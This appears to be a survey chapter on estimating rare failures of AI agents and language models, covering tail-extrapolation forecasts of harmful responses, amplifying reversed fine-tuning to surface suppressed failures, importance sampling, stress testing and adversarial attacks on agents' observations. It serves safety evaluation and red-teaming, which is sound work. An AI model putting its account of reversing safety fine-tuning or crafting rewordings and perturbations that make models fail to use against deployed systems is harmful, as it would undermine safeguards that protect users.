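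A more realistic experiment gave better results. The researchers sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation. When no evaluation query had a probability above 0.5 of eliciting that information but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

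The paper also forecasts the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets one response:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The probability of at least one bad response can be high even if each query's probability $p_i$ of producing one is low. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each will produce at least one bad response 63% of the time. Forecasts of this risk based on 1,000 evaluation queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

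### Where the straight line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The tail has to stay straight as far as the scale of the deployment, and the evaluation set has to include the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores.

The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because the true scores bend below the line, and too low if the tail is heavier. Even if the tail is straight, the forecast has some error, because ten points determine a line only roughly. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the standard method also treats the highest score in a sample as slightly more common than it typically is, which makes the forecast climb too fast. This may help explain why only 34% of the main misuse forecasts in Jones and colleagues were underestimates.

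A kind of input missing from the evaluation set is more dangerous, because it makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had used one model with one set of instructions to generate both their evaluation and deployment queries, which are probably more alike than queries from real users.

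Small changes in wording can also affect the failure rate. Angell and colleagues found a request to which the model Phi-4 responded harmfully about one time in a million. One of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the probability to 19%.

The same problem arises outside language models. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained an agent to cross a grid, where about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. They scored each layout by the agent's regret. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually contained none with many traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three on average. No method of fitting the line can fix this if the agent's scores on ordinary layouts carry no information about how it handles traps. By the rule of three, 96 layouts are too few to rule out a kind of layout that makes up 3% of the total.

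They propose changing the agent. They repeatedly split a large set of training layouts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and trained the agent to reduce the error in forecasts from the first set to the second. This cut the squared forecast error on new layouts by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for higher return. After a simple statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training. The training set has to contain the rare layouts, so the method helps more with repeated forecasts about known dangers than with unknown ones. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy.

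### Measuring a failure where it is common

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, or ALE, extrapolates across versions of a model instead of across queries. It estimates how often a model will fail on a fixed prompt after fine-tuning has made the failure rare. Reichherzer and colleagues start from the changes that fine-tuning made to the probability of each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Reversing those changes, and then going further in the same direction, should make the failure common again:

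$$\log p_s = \log p_{\text{before}} + s\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $s = -1$ this is the fine-tuned model, at $s = 0$ it is the model before fine-tuning, and at higher values it is an artificial model that fails more often than either.

The researchers next choose how much amplification to use. The failure rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve eventually flattens, and a measurement taken there would give the wrong slope. To avoid labeling outputs at every strength, they approximate the curve's shape by measuring how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values at $s = 0$. They then select the strongest amplification, $s^*$, that is still on the straight part of the curve.

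They then label about 1,000 outputs at that strength and extrapolate back:

$$\hat P(s) = \hat P(s^*)\, e^{(s - s^*)\,g}$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the log failure rate with respect to $s$, and the researchers can estimate it from samples at a single strength. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing outputs, so $g$ equals the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing output changes with $s$. They can calculate that rate of change for each sampled failure from token probabilities they already have.

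In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at $s^* = 4.5$, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be about 1.8 in 100,000. A slope 10% higher or lower would change that estimate by a factor of about 2.4, because the error grows exponentially with distance.

ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, at rates down to a few in 100,000. In a related comparison, direct sampling limited to 1,024 rollouts per target found no failures for 30 of 49 targets. ALE mainly reduces the number of labels needed, since it also samples many unlabeled outputs to choose $s^*$. Some of the direct counts were themselves rough, since a count of five failures, the minimum accepted, has a relative error of about 45%.

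The method works only if fine-tuning actually suppressed the failure and the logarithm of the failure rate stays close to a straight line from $s^*$ to the target. It also requires the full token probabilities of both models. The estimates are sensitive to the choice of $s^*$. When the researchers moved it one unit further toward the flat part of the curve, only 6 of 35 estimates in one experiment stayed within a factor of three. On one coding task, 698 of the 1,024 amplified outputs failed, and extrapolating the line would have overestimated the two target rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the outputs fail, but the researchers added that rule after seeing direct counts for this task.

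Another estimate was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. For a program that reads files from users, ALE estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, but direct sampling found 8 in 100,000. Only 12% of those failures matched a program that had also failed under amplification. The fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe function for loading files, so reversing the fine-tuning mostly brought back the unsafe one. All eight remaining failures used the safe function but handled an error incorrectly. Reweighting the amplified outputs by importance sampling gave an even worse estimate, about 24 times too low.

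All 41 targets come from one model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more ways to fail, and amplification might make only some of them common.

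## Searching for failures and estimating how often they happen

ALE makes rare failures common by changing the agent. In a simulator, an evaluator can instead keep the agent unchanged and choose the situations in which it is most likely to fail.

Testing an agent on hard situations can help an engineer find failures to repair and help an operator estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. The failure rate on hard situations is a poor estimate of the ordinary rate unless the evaluator corrects for having picked them. With importance sampling, the evaluator draws hard situations more often than they occur in ordinary use, then corrects the estimate by giving each failure in them less weight.

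### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used one method both to search for failures and to estimate how often they happen. They tested it on a simulated car that had to drive around a randomly generated track without touching a wall, and on a simulated human body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The evaluator chooses the starting condition $x$, which is the track or the pose, and chance determines the rest. The method relies on an estimate of $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails from $x$.

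A neural network can learn to predict $f$ from examples of failures, but a good agent rarely fails. The median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, and it had been trained for fewer than 300,000. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell more often. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise was being added to the agent's actions. To get a prediction for the finished agent, they set the last two inputs to match it.

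This works if the weaker versions fail from starting conditions similar to those that make the finished agent fail. In the simplest case, $f(x)$ is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the agent's overall weakness. A version that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples of difficult starting conditions. The predictor may badly misjudge how weak the finished agent is, but this does little harm because it scales every prediction by the same factor and leaves the order of the starting conditions unchanged.

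To search for a failure, the evaluator draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this until the agent fails. Predictions take almost no computation compared with running the simulator.

### How importance sampling corrects the count

To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator draws $n$ starting conditions $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from a proposal, a distribution $q$ that favors difficult cases. If $p_X$ is the original distribution of starting conditions, and $C_t$ is 1 when episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

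$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, C_t$$

If the proposal distribution draws some starting pose 50 times as often as the original distribution does, a failure from that pose counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The extra draws and the smaller weight cancel, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can draw every starting condition from which the agent can fail.

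Proposals differ in how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is smallest when

$$q^*(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\; p_X(x)$$

Since every valid proposal gives the same average, the best one minimizes the mean square of the weighted outcomes, $\int p_X(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)\,dx$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least $\big(\int \sqrt{f(x)}\,p_X(x)\,dx\big)^2$, and $q^*$ reaches that bound.

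A made-up example shows why the formula contains a square root. Suppose 1% of poses are hard and the agent falls 1% of the time when it starts from them, but only one time in a million when it starts from the other 99%. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 9,900. The square roots of the two failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, so the best proposal multiplies the ratio of hard to ordinary poses by 100. About half the episodes then start from hard poses, and the agent falls about once in 200 episodes. The evaluator needs about 1/26 as many episodes as random testing would for an equally precise estimate.

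Drawing poses in proportion to $f$ itself would give an estimate with exactly the same variance as random testing, if every pose carries some risk of a fall. It would make 99% of the episodes hard and produce a fall about every 100 episodes, but a fall from an ordinary pose would have about 10,000 times the weight of a fall from a hard one.

Nobody knows the true $f$, so the evaluator uses the prediction $\hat f$ instead. To sample from the resulting proposal, the evaluator can draw a starting condition from the original distribution, keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, and otherwise draw again. Each failure then gets the weight $Z/\sqrt{\hat f(X_t)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over the original distribution. If every prediction is four times too high, $Z$ and the square root both double, so the weight doesn't change.

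A wrong predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as its predictions are never zero where the agent can fail. This is because the weights use the proposal's own probability of drawing each case, and the failures come from running the real agent. If the predictions are poor, more episodes go to uninformative cases, and the estimate takes longer to converge.

### Finding a failure is much cheaper than estimating a rate

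Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in five agents for each task. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| Goal | Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a first failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find a first failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
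| Estimate the failure rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of more than 3,000, but the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. Some of this difference would remain even with a perfect predictor, because an evaluator can find a failure by concentrating on a single weakness but has to account for all of them to estimate the rate. In the example with hard and ordinary poses, always starting from a hard pose would find a fall 99 times as fast as random testing, while the best possible proposal makes estimation only 26 times as efficient.

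Random search took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure. Guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times faster overall.

Better estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so an evaluator relying on those tests would have had to pick one of the 36 at random. The version chosen using the predictor-based estimates failed less than a third as often as the random choice. Taking the last version would have been a poor strategy, because reliability rose and fell during training.

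### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

The predictor can't learn about failures that the weaker versions never had. An early version of a walking robot might always fall before reaching the stairs, for example, so its records would contain no falls on stairs. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

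A simpler search reran the starting conditions from which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this search needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starting poses while still failing from others, so the search found nothing until it fell back on random poses. The trained predictor did better because it could identify new poses that resembled the ones that had led to failures.

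Missing one kind of failure may not matter much in a search, because any other failure will do, but it can make an estimate of the failure rate too low. Suppose the agent in the example has a second group of hard poses, also 1% of the total and also with a 1% chance of a fall, but the predictor rates them as ordinary. The true failure rate is now about 2 in 10,000. The proposal draws the second group in only 0.5% of episodes, so a test of 1,000 episodes has a 95% chance of including no falls from it, and the estimate will typically be about half the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, a single fall from the second group has such a large weight that it raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but an evaluator runs only one and will probably get a rate that is too low.

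Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposals covered the failures well, because missing an important group would have made the estimates vary wildly. They checked the estimates against millions of random episodes, which an evaluator would not normally have. They also say that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities, which makes it less likely to miss a dangerous region. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data.

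As a further safeguard, they suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. However, it can correct the guided estimate only when failures are common enough for random testing to find them, and the guided method is most useful when failures are rare.

### The most likely crash

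Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode starts. Other methods control what happens during it. Adaptive stress testing, as Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, describe it, searches for the most likely collisions by controlling the pedestrians in a driving simulator and the noise in the car's observations. If $d_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and the disturbances are independent, the goal is to find the sequence that solves

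$$\max_{d_1, \dots, d_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(d_t) \quad \text{subject to the agent failing}$$

The sum of the logarithms is the log-probability of the whole sequence. Maximizing it steers the search away from improbable scenarios, such as a dozen pedestrians jumping in front of the car at once, when a more likely sequence would also cause a crash.

The probability of the most likely crash sequence is only a lower bound on the failure rate. If that sequence has a probability of one in a billion, the failure rate could be about one in a billion, or one in a thousand if a million other sequences are about as likely and also end in a crash. For continuous disturbances, the search maximizes a probability density, which doesn't give even a lower bound. Adaptive stress testing therefore finds a plausible way for the agent to fail without estimating how often it fails.

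Kuutti and colleagues object that pedestrians would be to blame for most of the collisions the method had found, and that researchers had tried it only on a simple rule-based driving system. In their own test, they trained an adversary to drive the car in front of the tested car and rewarded it for getting the tested car to come dangerously close. They limited the adversary's speed and acceleration to keep its driving plausible, and did not alter the tested car's observations.

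They tested two neural networks that had learned to follow another car at a safe distance, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated driving, and the results suggested that the imitation network was safer. Over 50,000 episodes against each network, however, the adversary caused 11,227 crashes with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement learning network. It also revealed that the imitation network kept accelerating to close a gap of more than two seconds even when the car in front was braking hard.

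The crash counts aren't failure rates, because they depend on how quickly the adversary learned and how often it repeated a successful trick. In each training run, the adversary tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, which varied widely between runs. An evaluator who wants to study a range of failures therefore needs several runs.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Failures are easy to find in some settings. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues observe in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that it is trivial to show that a car can crash in city traffic. They argue that it is more useful to know how often an agent fails and which kinds of failure are most common.

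Their method requires a score $s(x)$ that measures how safe an episode was, such as how close a rocket landed to its target, and it counts a failure when the score is at or below a threshold $\gamma$. It starts with cases drawn from the original distribution and moves them toward failure in stages. At stage $k$, the relative weight of a case is

$$\rho_k(x) = p_X(x)\, e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\; s(x) - \gamma)}$$

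The number $\beta_k$ is zero at first and increases with each stage, so safe cases gradually lose weight while failures keep theirs. If $Z_k$ is the total weight at stage $k$, the failure probability is

$$p = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}} \times (\text{share of failures at stage } K)$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of cases. If five ratios are each about 0.1 and half of the final cases are failures, the failure probability is about 5 in a million.

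The method moves cases toward failure using the gradient of the safety score, which measures how a small change to a case would affect the score. It also uses a neural network to reshape the space of cases so that successive stages overlap more, which makes the ratios easier to estimate.

The method can start without any failures because the graded score shows which safe episodes came closest to failing. Uesato and colleagues knew only whether the agent fell, and they argue that standard staged methods would work poorly with only that record. They used the weaker versions of the agent to make up for the missing information.

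Sinha and colleagues' clearest result compares two agents in a racing game, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer. Over two million random trials, their mean rewards were 903 and 899 respectively, a gap far too large to be due to chance with that many trials. Although AttentionAgentRacer had the slightly higher mean, it failed more than twice as often. It received a reward of 150 or less, which counted as a failure, about once in 40,000 episodes, compared with once in 105,000 for WorldModelRacer.

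In 50,000 to 100,000 simulations, random testing would find only a few failures of either agent. Its estimates had a typical error of about 100%, compared with 48% and 35% for the staged method. Only the staged method could tell the agents apart at this level of failure.

The staged method's advantage over random testing depends on how rare the failure is. In theory, the gain in efficiency grows roughly as $1/(p \log(p)^2)$, where $p$ is the probability of failure. On a simple test problem, random testing was better for failures more common than about one in a thousand, because the staged method's extra simulations weren't worthwhile.

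Staged methods can also do worse than random testing on rare failures. Sinha and colleagues tested a Mountain Car controller that other researchers had proved would succeed from a range of positions if the car started at rest. When they added a slight random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million. The failures lay in an irregularly shaped region that was hard to explore. A standard staged method estimated the failure rate less accurately than random testing, as did Sinha and colleagues' own method without its neural network. Their full method was more accurate than random testing.

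All these rates also depend on the distribution $p_X$ that the evaluator chose. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of tracks or wind gusts is known, and they warn that a gap between the simulated distribution and the real one could make people overconfident. Importance sampling doesn't fix errors in $p_X$, because it only corrects for drawing samples from the proposal instead of $p_X$.

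### Searches that stop at the first failure

Much of the recent work is on searching. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. They train it on pairs consisting of a series of control inputs $x$ and the system's resulting behavior $y$. A second network learns a score $S$ that is higher for behavior closer to a failure, and the search then samples from

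$$p_\beta(x, y) \propto p_\theta(x, y)\, e^{\beta S(x, y)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the diffusion model's distribution. A larger β pushes the samples further toward failure. The method generates a batch of candidates, runs one of them in the real simulator, and uses the result to improve the score before trying again.

Khandait and colleagues prove that this tilting makes failures more common if the score generally ranks them above safe cases. In their tests on a simulated automatic transmission, the ranking was poor for requirements about which gear is engaged, because many different inputs produce the same gear changes. The score therefore gave the search little direction, and the method never found a violation of two of those requirements. FReaK, an existing tool that searches a simplified linear model of the system, found violations of all ten transmission requirements in every run, after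 fewer than ten simulations on average.

DiffTilt did better on some harder problems. For a line of five cars that had to keep a minimum distance apart, it needed 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with about 110 for FReaK. DiffTilt's figure excludes the 4,000 example trajectories used to train the diffusion model, though the same model was also used for five other requirements on the cars.

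The DiffTilt paper describes tilted sampling as a form of importance sampling, but DiffTilt stops when it finds a failure and doesn't report a failure rate. Reweighting its samples would only estimate the failure rate under the diffusion model, which doesn't have to represent the system accurately.

A much simpler approach relies on human judgment. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that people can often guess which versions of a task are hard. For instance, a pole is harder to balance if it starts at a steep angle. Their method first tests the regions people expect to be hard, and it spreads its tests evenly so that it eventually reaches failures nobody suspected. It doesn't use rewards, which may contain no useful information about a good agent. In the pole-balancing task, for example, every successful episode has the same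 return.

They tested agents that failed in between 0.06% and 0.23% of random tests. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, including results for MDPFuzz, an earlier method guided largely by rewards:

| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
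| Walking humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

On the pole-balancing and landing tasks, all four specialized methods that Lin and colleagues tried for comparison needed more tests than random testing. One reason is that some methods concentrate on a small region, which works well only if that region contains failures. On Mountain Car, low rewards surrounded the region where the agent failed, so MDPFuzz found it quickly. However, MDPFuzz received 2,000 successful test cases before it started, and including them brings its total close to that of random testing. The human guess was slightly off on this task, because the failures were not quite at the expected starting position.

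Lin and colleagues' method gains much less than Uesato and colleagues' predictor, which needed about 200 times fewer episodes than random testing even for driving agents that failed about as often as these. But Lin and colleagues' method needs no training records. It does not provide a failure rate, because it deliberately places each test far from the previous ones, with no known probability for each choice, and importance weights cannot be calculated without that probability.

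### Rare outputs of language models

A language model's output can vary because the input is random or because the model's words are sampled at random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, say that earlier work by Wu and Hilton (2025) dealt with the first kind of randomness. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next one, and built their proposals by searching for inputs that had this effect. Yang and colleagues keep the input fixed and estimate how often random sampling will produce a rare output.

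A language model suits importance sampling in one respect, because it supplies the exact probability of every token it generates. If $p$ is the original model and $q$ is the proposal, the weight of an output $y$ with $L$ tokens is

$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens before position $\ell$. The difficulty is that small differences multiply. If each token is 10% less likely under the proposal than under the original model, an output of 50 tokens has a weight of about 194.

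In Iterative Unalignment, the proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. Yang and colleagues show that the variance of an estimate from $N$ outputs is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the true probability of the event, $r$ is the share of the proposal's outputs that contain it, and $D$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways it can happen. If half of the outputs contain the event and the amplification is perfectly even, 100 outputs are enough for a standard error of 10%. If $D$ is 100, the same standard error takes about 20,000 outputs.

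Training must make the event common under the proposal without favoring some versions of it too strongly. The event may never occur at first, so the method trains the proposal to increase a substitute score that provides guidance from the start. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the substitute might be the probability of issuing a delete command. The method subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities and strengthens it when the importance weights become too uneven.

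The substitute should cover every important version of the event, even if it also covers harmless outputs, which only waste some samples. If it leaves out one way of causing the failure, the proposal may almost never produce failures of that kind, and the estimate will usually be too low, as ALE's was for the file-reading program.

Most of the tests by Yang and colleagues used a simple event, the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a short text. This let them calculate reference probabilities as low as one in a billion from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the token to appear. One test used 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. The method needed about 1,100 outputs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference probability, while random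 sampling would need about 92 million. Even with the training of the proposal included, which took 38,400 more outputs, the method was about 950 times as efficient as random sampling.

The gains were smaller for events that could happen in more complicated ways. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the method did best on an event with a probability of about 4 in a million. It needed 196 times fewer outputs than random sampling, but the advantage fell to 11-fold once training was included. For an event with a probability of 8 in 100,000, random sampling was more efficient overall.

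An evaluator also can't tell from the samples alone whether the proposal has missed something. Yang and colleagues monitor how even the importance weights are, but they acknowledge that the weights can look even when an entire kind of event is missing from the sample. They could check their estimates because they had chosen events with known probabilities. The probability that an agent deletes a database isn't known, so an estimate of it can't be checked this way. Their experiments also stopped at texts of 50 tokens, far shorter than the record of an agent's work on a long task.

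## Testing against adversaries, and what robustness costs

Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how likely the hard cases are. Those probabilities are sometimes unknown, and they don't hold when someone is trying to make the agent fail. An evaluator can instead define a set of permitted conditions and score the agent under the one where it performs worst. The conditions can include how the environment responds to the agent, what the agent observes, or how an opponent plays.

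### The worst dynamics

An agent's task is usually modeled mathematically as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Engineers often have to estimate these probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the estimates are often inaccurate and that the errors can greatly change the solution.

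A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set $U$ of possible dynamics. The aim is to find the policy with the highest mean return under the dynamics that suit it least:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in U}\;\mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, P]$$

Researchers treat this as a game in which the designer chooses the policy $\pi$ and an adversary then chooses the dynamics $P$. An evaluator with a finished policy only has to solve for the adversary's choice of $P$.

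Even computing the worst case can be extremely hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this using a traveler who moves at random between $n$ towns, with nature setting the probability of taking each road. The traveler starts in the home town and earns a reward of 1 for each visit to it, and nothing elsewhere. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so the total reward is lowest when the traveler comes home as late as possible. The probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those on the roads out of it do, so nature can't set each town's probabilities independently. Under this constraint, nature can push the total discounted reward down to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if the map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient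 solution for all maps, so computing the worst case must be at least as hard.

The usual way around this is to assume that the states aren't linked. Under this assumption, called rectangularity, nature chooses the dynamics at each state separately. The worst-case value of a policy from state $s$ then satisfies

$$v(s) = \min_{P_s \in U_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

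where $U_s$ is the set of dynamics allowed at that state and $r$ is the reward for the step. A computer can start with any guess for the values, apply the formula at every state, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes at most 44 passes to make the error a hundred times smaller.

Finding the best robust policy isn't much harder than finding the best ordinary one. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) reports that one standard algorithm took a little under twice as long on robust problems as on ordinary ones when the problems had 500 states, and almost five times as long when they had 2,000.

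### Why separate worst cases exaggerate danger

Rectangularity makes the calculation feasible by giving nature more freedom than it may really have. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each either blue or green. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its exact color.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if the ball is red, and the urn contains between 10 and 50 blue balls. The chance of winning is 30 in 90, or one third, whatever the mix. But the two announcements are separate steps, so rectangularity allows the worst case to use a different mix for each. With 10 blue balls at the first step, the chance that the ball isn't green is 40 in 90. With 50 blue balls at the second, the chance that a non-green ball is red is 30 in 80. Multiplying these gives a worst case of one sixth, which is half the true chance and impossible for any actual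 urn.

The exaggeration grows with the number of states. A robot that has to pass through ten rooms, and normally gets through each one 99% of the time, completes 90% of its trips. If conditions in any one room could lower that room's success rate to 90%, the rectangular worst case lowers it in all ten, and the robot completes only 35% of its trips. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), such simultaneous bad luck rarely happens in practice.

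Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed a budget that limits how many states can deviate from their normal dynamics. If at most two of the ten rooms can go wrong, the robot's worst case is 75%. But the budget links the states again, which can make the problem computationally hard again. The 2024 paper proves that for deterministic policies in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one, unless a large class of problems that most experts believe are hard is actually easy.

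Nature may also have too much freedom to change its choices over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and nature decides which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time has a return of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only the first time, and uses the result to pick the rewarded action from then on, has a return of 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74, if nature has to keep its first choice. If nature could swap the actions after the first round, the second agent's return would fall to 0.45, and the agent that always tosses a coin would look better.

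Whether to allow such changes depends on the application. Iyengar suggests that they may be reasonable for road traffic, where conditions can shift before a driver returns to the same junction, but less so for a data network, where events happen much faster. If a policy responds only to the current state and the task is discounted and never ends, allowing nature to change its choice does not make the worst case any worse. The problem therefore mainly affects agents that learn from earlier events in the episode.

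All these errors make the agent look worse than it is. As long as the true dynamics are in the set, an evaluator can rely on a good rectangular score, but a bad one may reflect a combination of conditions that could never occur.

### Changing what the agent sees

An adversary can also alter the agent's observations without changing the environment. For example, a car's satellite positioning may be wrong by a few meters, though the car's actual position is unaffected. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) was an early demonstration that small changes to the screen could disrupt agents playing Atari games. An alteration designed for one agent often worked on another that had learned the same game.

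The usual rule is that the adversary may replace the true state $s$ with any observation in a small set $B(s)$ around it, at every step. The strongest possible attack is then

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \quad \text{where } \hat s_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t) \text{ and } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t)$$

Here $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing the false observation $\hat s_t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

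*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for the most damaging false observations as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The agent's policy is fixed, so to the adversary it is part of the environment. The adversary's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary without access to the agent's internal workings.

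Attackers are much more effective when they look ahead. Earlier attacks mostly tried to cause a bad action at each step. One of the strongest could make a simulated robot stop moving, which left it with a small positive return. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained made the robot walk in the wrong direction, which gave it a large negative return.

They also showed that the weakness can arise without a neural network. In a small grid world, they computed the best policy exactly. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one square led it into traps repeatedly, because the best route ran close to them. A more cautious route might be slightly longer but much harder to disrupt.

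The size of the permitted change affects how seriously to take a result. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a trained attacker reduced an agent's score at the game Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the agent was fragile. But an ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so a normal camera couldn't record changes this small. The attacker would have to interfere with the agent's software, and someone with that much access might have easier ways to do harm.

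### A score under attack is only an upper bound

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also compares several attacks on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The agent and the permitted error are the same in every row:

| Attack | Mean return |
|---|---|
| None | 5,687 |
| Random errors | 5,261 |
| Largest immediate change in the agent's actions | 1,759 |
| Actions that the agent's learned values rate worst | 268 |
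| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | −872 |
| The paper's own attacker, PA-AD | −2,580 |

An evaluator who tested only random errors would have concluded that the agent was robust. Each stronger attack shows that the previous score overstated the agent's worst-case performance, and the true worst case may be lower than −2,580.

PA-AD divides the attack between two parts. One learns which way to push the agent's actions, and the other calculates an observation error that pushes them that way. This makes learning easier when the agent's actions have far fewer dimensions than its observations. The paper proves that the best attack of this form is as strong as any attack within the budget, but not that training will find it. On another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, PA-AD reduced the agent's return to −356, while the older trained attacker reduced it to −660.

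Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a name to the gap between measured and true robustness. They define it for a classifier's loss, but for an agent's return it would be

$$\text{obscurity} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{attack used}] - \min_{\text{permitted attacks}} \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{attack}]$$

An agent's score under attack can't be lower than its true worst-case score, and it is much higher when the attack misses serious weaknesses. A high score under attack could therefore mean that the agent is robust or only that this particular attack doesn't work well against it.

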